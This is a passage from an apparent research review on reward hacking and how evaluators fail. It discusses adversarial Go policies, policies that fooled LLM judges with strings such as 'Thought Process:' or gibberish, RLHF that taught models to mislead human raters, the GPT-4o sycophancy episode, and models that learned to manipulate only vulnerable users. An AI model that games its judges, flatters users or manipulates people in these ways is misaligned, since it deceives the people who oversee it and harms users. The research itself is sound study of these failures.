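Adversarial training is meant to improve a reward model's worst-case accuracy by finding bad outputs that score highly before the policy learns to produce them. Bukharin and colleagues paired each answer from their attack with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and labeled the ordinary one as better, without asking a person. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. Their attack no longer worked after two rounds.

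Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional one. But in the test with a gold model, the best policy was only slightly better than before. The reward model's average accuracy on the original RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. So nearly all of the benefit was in robustness, which a benchmark of typical outputs would not measure. The whole process took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF. Adding many more attack examples made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another.

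A model that resists one attack may still fail against the next, as the history of image classifiers shows. Bukharin and colleagues searched only readable text, so we don't know how their reward models would handle the kind of gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found later. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding such gibberish to adversarial training. A stronger policy may also make new kinds of mistakes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that when a model that checks each step of a solution is trained on a fixed set of mistakes, it falls behind as the problem-solving model improves and its errors get harder to spot. The paper proposes training the checker against an opponent.

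Bukharin and colleagues' method can find a flaw only when two reward models disagree. If both have learned the same mistake from their raters, they agree on the bad answer and the method misses it. Greater robustness could make systematic bias matter more, because a policy that can train for three times as long has more time to learn what raters get wrong. This is an inference, because the experiment did not measure rater error.

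### Why averaging reward models is not enough

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, often by taking their average. This cancels errors that the models make independently, but not errors that they share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and an independent part with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of n models then has an error with a standard deviation of

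√(0.25 + 1/n)

That is 1.12 points for one model, 0.71 for four and 0.51 for a hundred. No number of models brings it below 0.5.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for the trained policy. If the reward models have no shared bias, the policy's expected gold reward approaches the best achievable value as the ensemble grows, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If they share a bias, the trained policy instead approaches the one that is optimal for the biased average.

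*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles of reward models trained on human choices reduced reward hacking but did not prevent several real cases of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a group of model judges to train a policy on school mathematics. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but accuracy still fell late in training while the reward kept rising, apparently because the policy had found strategies that earned high scores from all the judges.

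Reward models that learn from the same raters share those raters' mistakes, and averaging the models' scores reproduces the mistakes more consistently. Suppose the raters' misjudgment gives the answer with the invented trial a 0.5-point lead over an honest answer, and each reward model adds an independent error to this lead with a standard deviation of 1 point. A single model then scores the false answer higher 69% of the time, and the average of a hundred models scores it higher practically every time.

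## Do stronger optimizers find more adversarial inputs?

Models find more adversarial inputs when their training is longer or more targeted, but there is little evidence that more skilled models find more. The clearest example of targeted training comes from the board game Go, where a program that amateurs can beat learned to defeat the strongest public program. Ordinary training can also produce plainly unnatural outputs. In two experiments, language models learned to answer questions with a stock phrase, a single symbol or gibberish because the model checking their answers accepted it.

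### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined before a move. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

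KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The researchers trained their adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position but did not use its internal weights. Since the adversary started with random weights and would have lost nearly every game, they first matched it with early versions of KataGo, then with stronger ones that searched more.

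Their first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

Another adversary, trained against the patched version of KataGo with about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training, found a different weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Human players would avoid the mistake. These positions are the Go equivalent of adversarial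 inputs because KataGo's network rates them highly and people would not.

The adversary itself loses to amateur Go players, and letting it search beyond 600 visits did not raise its win rate. It succeeded because it was trained to exploit a particular weakness in KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to exploit the same weakness by studying the game records, and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

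More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% when it used ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

In the comparison with RLHF, KataGo corresponds to the reward model and the adversary to the policy. The comparison is loose because the adversary started from random weights and had no reason to play normally, whereas an RLHF policy starts from a model of human text. The Go result shows that a very capable system can still have severe flaws and that training an adversary can expose them, but a policy with a KL penalty might not reach them.

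### Each patch stops the attack it was built for

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, a version of KataGo using only 32 visits won all 50 games against the adversary. But after the adversary trained further against patched versions, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first new defence, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new program that used a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case that type of network caused the ring weakness. They then trained adversaries against each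 defended program.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from several adversaries. Most used a variation of the ring, but the one that won 91% of its games used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. Training that adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

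The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, the adversary that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits won 27% at 65,536. The adversary that won 81% against the nine-round program at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096, and more training did not help.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, partly because a successful attack can take less than 5% of the compute used to train its target. But that comparison includes all of KataGo's original training. Within the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, so finding a new attack takes more compute than blocking a known one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues thought that much more of this defensive training might eventually make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of compute, but the experiments up to 2024 did not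 reach that point.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Training the network on attacks cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a newly trained attacker then found a different weak point.

### When "Thought process:" counts as an answer

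Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a weakness by accident during ordinary training, whereas the Go researchers had looked for weaknesses deliberately. They were training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as the policy, using a Qwen model with 72 billion as the judge. The judge received each question, the policy's response and a correct reference answer, and checked whether the response matched the reference.

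The policy made one pass through 30,000 questions, attempting each four times. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence rose sharply. It then answered 94% of 5,000 new questions with only the words "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of its responses as correct.

This happened despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. The penalty depends on how improbable the whole response was at the start, so it does little to prevent a very short one. Suppose a response has four tokens, each with a starting probability of one in 10,000. Making that response certain adds about 37 nats of divergence, which is a penalty of 0.37 points, while a correct answer earns 1 point. The researchers also rescaled the rewards, which changes the exact trade-off. At the same weight, the penalty for the nonsense string that Kwa and colleagues found would be about 13 points.

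Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges on ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". The table gives each judge's false positive rate, which is the share of these responses it accepted. The average covers all ten responses on five sets of questions, and the last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
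|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

False positive rates did not fall consistently as judges got larger. Among seven Qwen models, the smallest had the lowest rate but often rejected correct answers. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had fairly low rates and good judgment, but the rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The researchers suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare their own solution, rather than the response they are supposed to check, with the reference. When they removed the question from the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter judge's rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

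Asking a judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Extra training worked much better. The researchers generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the whole set. The judge accepted the ten empty responses only 0.1% of the time on average, although none of them had been in its training data, and it still agreed closely with human judges on real answers. However, the test used a fixed list of responses, and the Go experiments show that a defence can perform very differently against an opponent trained to beat it.

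### A better checker that was easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this time on mathematics with no KL penalty. A hand-written program first compared each answer with the correct one. Such programs rarely accepted wrong answers but rejected 14% of correct ones on average, for example when the model wrote an angle in degrees instead of radians. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model therefore rechecked every answer the program rejected.

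With this second check, the policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3, compared with 55.0 with the program alone. The researchers then trained the checker on about 20,000 examples. Among the answers that the program had rejected, the trained checker recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and was wrong less often when it accepted one.

Training with the improved checker went normally for about 450 iterations, or roughly 3.7 million answers from the policy. The checker's reward then rose suddenly, and the reward according to GPT-4o, the gold standard, soon fell steeply. The policy had begun to give answers such as a single opening bracket or a long string of gibberish. Its best benchmark score was 55.6, worse than with the original checker. The same failure appeared after about 400 steps on another mathematics dataset and about 200 steps on science questions.

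The gibberish is the strongest evidence here that ordinary training can reach long, unnatural outputs without help. With no KL penalty, only the policy's own sampling limited which outputs it tried, and over millions of attempts that limit did not prevent gibberish. The policy may have reached it through a series of smaller changes, each of which the checker rewarded.

The researchers tested how easily different checkers could be fooled by trying 13 kinds of misleading answer on 471 problems. The extra training had raised the rate at which their checker accepted single symbols from 23.6% to 29.5%. Its acceptance rate for gibberish had fallen from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet the policy still learned to exploit gibberish. A low average acceptance rate offers little protection because a policy can repeat any string that works.

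Huang and colleagues' results for large judges look better than those of Zhao and colleagues. Qwen2.5 72B accepted only 0.4% of the single symbols. The prompt is one likely reason, since Huang and colleagues usually left out the question for judges without special training and told them to reject nonsense.

Another checker, with 3 billion parameters, gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. It accepted at most 1.1% of answers in each of the main categories of misleading answer. When the researchers trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold standard, and the policy was still improving at step 550. They suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. This is consistent with the earlier result from Raychev and colleagues, in which the largest policy peaked much sooner under a reasoning judge.

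Both training failures would be obvious to anyone who read the outputs. This fits the view that people can correct adversarial inputs once they see them, but contradicts the stronger claim that training finds only fluent exploits. Neither experiment used human comparisons during training, so neither tests how quickly that feedback would have stopped the problem.

### Which flaws does training find first?

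Real judges have many overlapping flaws, which makes it hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding flaws deliberately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a 27-billion-parameter judge to score its answers against written criteria. A second copy of the judge checked each answer for one chosen feature and added 0.5 points if it was present. The researchers could then track the original score and the bonus separately.

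They planted four biases, one at a time, in two tasks. The table shows the training step at which exploitation began, which is when the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

| Planted bias | Instruction following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Never | 68 |
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| A particular format | 301 | Never |
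| Praise for the answer itself | 478 | 460 |

The policy was quicker to exploit a feature that already tended to appear in good answers. The researchers measured this tendency with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. For example, if a feature appears in 30% of successful answers and 20% of unsuccessful ones, the odds are 0.30/0.70 and 0.20/0.80, so the ratio is about 1.7. A ratio above 1 means training for good answers also makes the feature more common, even without a bonus.

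In both tasks, exploitation began later when the ratio was lower. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 and took more than 450 steps, while the other exploited biases had ratios of 0.86 to 1.09. With six cases, this pattern is only suggestive. The two biases that the policy never exploited may have been too rare in its answers, and the researchers think the policy might have found them with longer training.

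Exploitation usually spread fast once it began. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, even when the researchers made the bonus larger or smaller. When they asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for the other three features but only 66% for the format.

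The policy's ability therefore seems to have limited how fast it exploited this flaw. A more capable model could probably produce the format reliably from the start and exploit the bonus sooner, but the researchers tested only one policy.

The exploits here were readable text, and some harmed the policy's performance. The policy scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark before this training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

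### Steps, ability and intent

An optimizer can be stronger because it trains for more steps, starts from a more capable model, or is designed to fool the judge, and the evidence differs for each.

There is fairly strong evidence that more training steps uncover more flaws. With the same policy and judge, one planted bias took 68 steps to exploit and another took 460, and the improved mathematics checker worked for 450 iterations before it failed. A short test can therefore make a judge look safer than it is. Long training does not always lead to failure, though, as the checker that gave only verdicts was still reliable at step 550.

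The evidence that more capable optimizers find more adversarial inputs is weaker. The original mathematics checker also accepted many misleading answers in tests, but the policy never exploited this weakness during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger policy would have. Alternatively, the policy may have missed it by chance, because training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy produces one. The earlier comparisons of small and large policies gave mixed results, and extra search did not help the Go adversary.

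An optimizer can find adversarial inputs even when it is less capable than its target. The policy that learned to answer "Thought Process:" was a tenth of the size of its judge, and the Go adversary was a far worse player than KataGo. Making the target more capable does seem to help it, since the same Go adversary won fewer games as KataGo searched more. But these experiments did not compare optimizers of different abilities against the same target, so they cannot show how much an optimizer gains from being more capable.

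Intending to find adversarial inputs seems to have the largest effect. Bukharin and colleagues' deliberate attacks on reward models succeeded at least three times as often as ordinary over-optimization, and the nonsense strings that outscored GPT-5 also came from a search designed to find them. In both cases the intent came from the researchers, not the policy.

The Go adversary complicates this distinction because its reward was only for winning. It could in principle have won by playing better Go than KataGo, but exploiting one weakness was far easier. Ordinary training can also lead a model to exploit its judge when that is easier than giving better answers, even if nobody intended it.

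In adversarial Goodhart, described earlier, a capable model deliberately works out how its judge behaves and chooses its answers accordingly. Some released agents appear to do this when they cheat on tasks. Such a model would no longer need millions of attempts to find a flaw by chance.

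## Do people misjudge outputs more as models improve?

The best-known experiment on this question found that RLHF can make people worse at judging a model's outputs, but a later re-examination found serious flaws in the experiment. Few studies compare raters' errors across models of different ability. The evidence that training on people's approval exploits their errors is stronger than the evidence that greater capability does so by itself.

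### Three minutes to check a story

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people. They chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

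Each policy had 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers to this kind of question and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The programming task had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the team wrote a rule to approximate raters' verdicts. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the rule required a program to pass only the two easiest tests for its problem. The resulting score had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between raters.

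After training, 35 people experienced in reading and question answering judged the answers. They could consult the story and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which outputs came from the model after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
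|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, but raters accepted more of the wrong outputs after RLHF. Their false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programs. The researchers calculated this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

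In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss. We can work out roughly why. Let T be the share of right answers that raters accept and F the share of wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, then

approval = (T + F) / 2

error rate = (1 − T + F) / 2

Let F be the share of wrong answers that raters approved, and T the share of right answers they approved. If half of all answers are correct, the approval rate plus the raters' error rate equals F + 1/2, and the approval rate minus the error rate equals T − 1/2. Approval rose by 6.0 points and the error rate by 15.6. If correctness stayed near one half, raters therefore approved about 22 points more of the wrong answers and about 10 points fewer of the right ones. With the general reward model, the same calculation shows approval rising by about 17 points for wrong answers and 2 for right ones.

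Raters spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and tried slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of raters made more errors after RLHF than before.

The model had invented evidence before RLHF too, but some of it was nonsense or irrelevant to the answer. Afterwards its inventions were more convincing. Before RLHF, its wrong programs usually failed the first test that a rater wrote. Afterwards they often passed all three to five tests, and they were harder to read, so raters had to rely more on testing. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the model got better at the tasks and its wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

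### What the model never read

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that when they ran the original code to build on it, the model learned to give the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting policy already chose B 88.5% of the time.

They traced this to the stories, which the code had cut to at most 482 tokens each, less than a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues showed GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given the argument, the question and the two possible answers, but not the story, so it could not check quotations or facts.

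The team then gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Reward and accuracy both rose during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, reward had risen while accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%.

The missing story may not explain the hacking. When the team kept the newer model and the other changes but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. By their definition, the hacking had disappeared even without the story. The lack of information therefore explains why the policy failed to learn the right answers, but the newer model or the reasoning step may have stopped the hacking. Their definition is also strict, since a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays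 near 50% could still be learning to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model, and had no people judge the results. A model that is right 72% of the time could still make its remaining errors very persuasive, and only a new human study would show whether it does. On the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This limit might reward dense code that people find hard to follow, but they did not retrain a model to test this.

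Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because people in a hurry cannot check every answer against a long text. They added that judges in earlier experiments had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper never mentions this choice, and that the earlier judges had other ways to check an argument. Both sides have a point about how realistic the setup was. The raters did have the story, but at 5,000 tokens, or roughly 4,000 words, it was far longer than most people can read in three minutes. But a developer would try to avoid training a model on questions it has no means of answering.

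Both teams accept that optimizing for human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, but Chandna and colleagues doubt that this experiment shows how often that happens in ordinary RLHF with paid raters.

### When the judge lacks the evidence

A simple formula shows why missing information matters so much. Suppose the reward for an answer is

reward = c × (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) + q

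where q measures how convincing the argument sounds and c measures how much the judge's score depends on the truth. A judge who knows the story well might have a c of 1. For a judge who has never seen it, c is close to zero, and the policy can raise its reward only by sounding more convincing.

The policy also needs to be able to read the relevant part of the story. Otherwise it will be right about half the time whatever it does, so training with even an excellent judge would change little except its style. The original experiment had both problems. With the story restored, raising accuracy from 49% to 72% would add 0.23 points to the average reward at c = 1.

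The robot hand that seemed to grasp an object is a similar case, since the researchers fixed the problem by changing what raters could see. What raters know may matter more than how capable the policy is, because even a weak policy can exploit raters who lack the evidence, and a strong one may have little incentive to mislead raters who have it.

Capability could still make the problem worse indirectly, because developers give better models harder tasks, where raters know less and c is lower. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper on handing alignment research to AI, applies this argument to that research. It predicts that human feedback will train models to produce work that looks correct to reviewers, while answers become harder to verify and the volume of work forces reviewers to hurry. This prediction does not rest on measurements of how often reviewers miss errors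 in such work.

### Mistakes that people would make too

A wrong answer may be harder to notice if the person checking it would have made the same mistake. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked for such mistakes in 38 language models. It used a psychological theory that people keep several possibilities in mind and drop some too early when new information seems to settle the matter.

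In one of their examples, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. In an earlier experiment, 60% of people said it follows that Mary has an ace. The king reminds them of the first possibility, and they forget the second. But Mary need not have an ace, because John could have a queen and another player a jack while Sally has a king.

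Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. For each model, they calculated the share of its wrong answers that matched the prediction. This share tended to be higher for models with better Chatbot Arena ratings (correlation 0.364, p = 0.0247). The ratings account for about 13% of the variation in this share between models.

The finding is about the mix of errors. Better-rated models were no more accurate on these problems (the correlation was 0.004), and the researchers found no significant evidence that they committed more fallacies overall. Chatbot Arena ratings come from people's votes, so they partly measure how well a model pleases people. The researchers found a similar trend when they compared 19 of the models by the computing power used to train them. They draw no conclusion about the cause, which could be human reasoning in the training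 text or RLHF. They also did not have people check the answers, so they did not test whether raters would miss these errors more often.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) did include human participants. The study compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, up to GPT-4, on sums, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting a list. Early models often failed to answer the question. Larger models, especially those trained to follow instructions, gave more correct answers, but they also gave plausible wrong answers in many cases where earlier models had given none.

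In a separate study, people judged whether a model's outputs were correct. They often accepted wrong outputs, even on questions they recognised as difficult. The rate of such mistakes was low only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, both simple to check.

Suppose an older model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and gives no real answer to the other 50, while a newer one gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If people accept half of all wrong answers, they miss 10 errors with the older model and 20 with the newer one, even though the errors are no harder to spot. These figures are invented, but they show how the pattern Zhou and colleagues found could lead people to miss more errors. The study reported people's mistakes by question difficulty, not by model, so we can't tell from it whether the later models' errors were also more convincing. The models it tested are also old,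 and newer ones may decline to answer more often.

### Size, training and persuasion

The largest direct test of how model size affects people's beliefs concerns political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models that tried to change their mind on an issue. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

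Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. The increase was 1.8 points among models the researchers tuned for conversation in the same way. Models tuned by their own developers showed no reliable trend, and the estimate ranged from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 1.9. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

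The researchers also optimized some of the models for persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and kept the one with the highest predicted effect, which is best-of-n with a learned objective. For 12 draws, the drift is only about 1.6 nats per reply. This method made the openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive. If persuasiveness rises 1.8 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, a developer would need about 19 times as much computing power to get the same gain from size. A model with 8 billion parameters became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

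Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. After this optimization, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o had a share 12.5 points lower than the earlier version. When the researchers told it to rely on facts and evidence, the most persuasive strategy on average, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. The models were most persuasive when they made many claims, and a model that makes more claims may get more of them wrong. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

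Larger models with the same tuning were both more persuasive and more accurate. This fits the idea that capability improves honest answers as well as deceptive ones, so a larger model need not mislead people more overall. But the experiment differs importantly from rating, because many political questions have no correct answer and the participants were having a conversation rather than checking an output for errors. It still shows that even light optimization for people's reactions can matter more than a large increase in size.

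### What experts catch

Experts who check AI work also miss many errors. A 2026 study of *EduPanel*, a system of three AI agents that judges teaching videos, planted mistakes in the system's output and asked experts to verify it. The experts caught 44% of the planted mistakes and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

Experts did not always act on the problems they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings when the system's output contained a planted mistake, compared with 17% when it was correct. If developers trained on such ratings, an error that an expert had noticed could still enter the data. The study measures how much experts miss, but it does not compare stronger and weaker systems, so it does not show whether they miss more as models improve. Planted mistakes may also be easier or harder to notice than those a policy learns because they earn approval.

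### An update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose a flattering answer loses 0.3 points on the main reward and gains 0.5 on the reward from users. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery changes the total by

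0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.22

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is +0.02, so training starts to encourage flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI did not yet have a specific test for flattery and went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from OpenAI, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

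By the two-step test, this looks like systematic bias. The people who supplied the feedback approved of the outputs, while some people who looked more carefully had doubts. More thumbs-up data of the same kind would probably not have corrected the problem. But people recognised it within days, once the whole public had the model and OpenAI looked beyond the usual measures. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of each change. The case shows that a released system can exploit a human bias, but it provides little evidence about whether a more capable system would exploit it more, because the update changed how OpenAI trained an existing model.

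### Why a thumbs-up differs from a paid judgment

Chandna and colleagues treat feedback from users as a separate problem from feedback from paid raters. A paid rater usually follows written instructions and judges someone else's conversation. The developer can compare several raters' ratings, check them against known answers and pay a bonus for accuracy, as Wen and colleagues did. A user clicks a button to rate a conversation in which they have a personal stake. Someone who wants to hear that their business plan is brilliant may reward an answer that a paid rater would find silly.

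Users have some advantages in judging outputs, because they often know what they meant by a question and may find out later whether the advice worked or the program ran. But a click straight after the answer can't reflect what they learn later, which may be why OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

A policy can also learn to manipulate only some users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

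To see why this pays, suppose an honest answer earns 0.6 from every user, and a manipulative one earns 1 from vulnerable users and 0 from the rest. A policy that manipulates everyone earns an average of 0.02, far less than the 0.6 for honesty. One that manipulates only the vulnerable 2% earns

0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.608

The gain is tiny on average but large in the conversations where it occurs, so training can still reinforce the behaviour there. The behaviour is also easy to miss, because a random sample of 100 conversations would contain no vulnerable user about 13% of the time, and the average satisfaction score would hardly change. A policy has less opportunity to learn this from paid raters who see a mixed set of conversations, because it can infer little from the text about which rater will judge it. The experiment used simulated users, so it shows what a policy can learn from such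 feedback but doesn't measure how often real users are affected.

### Does help from AI reduce raters' errors?

Help from AI can make raters more accurate, depending on its form. *To Believe or Not To Believe*, a 2026 study of tools for checking AI answers, compared two such tools with reading the source document alone. One tool found relevant passages, and the other gave an explanation written by a language model. Both made people faster, but the explanations also made them rely more on the AI's answers, so they missed more of the wrong ones.

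*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) found a similar pattern at Google DeepMind. Human raters and an AI fact-checker judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time.

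The researchers then tested several kinds of help for raters on these difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict produced no significant gain over working alone, because it helped raters a great deal when the AI was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. The best overall method reached 91.3% accuracy by using the AI's verdict where it was confident and raters with evidence elsewhere.

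Raters also improved with practice, so their ability is not fixed while models improve. In a later round with the same pool of people, individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. On the difficult sentences, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. A tool that helps beginners can therefore hinder experienced raters.

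The newest results come from debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this and related methods with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

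Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, and in half the cases that statement was false. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Reading both sides helped people correct themselves, although 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

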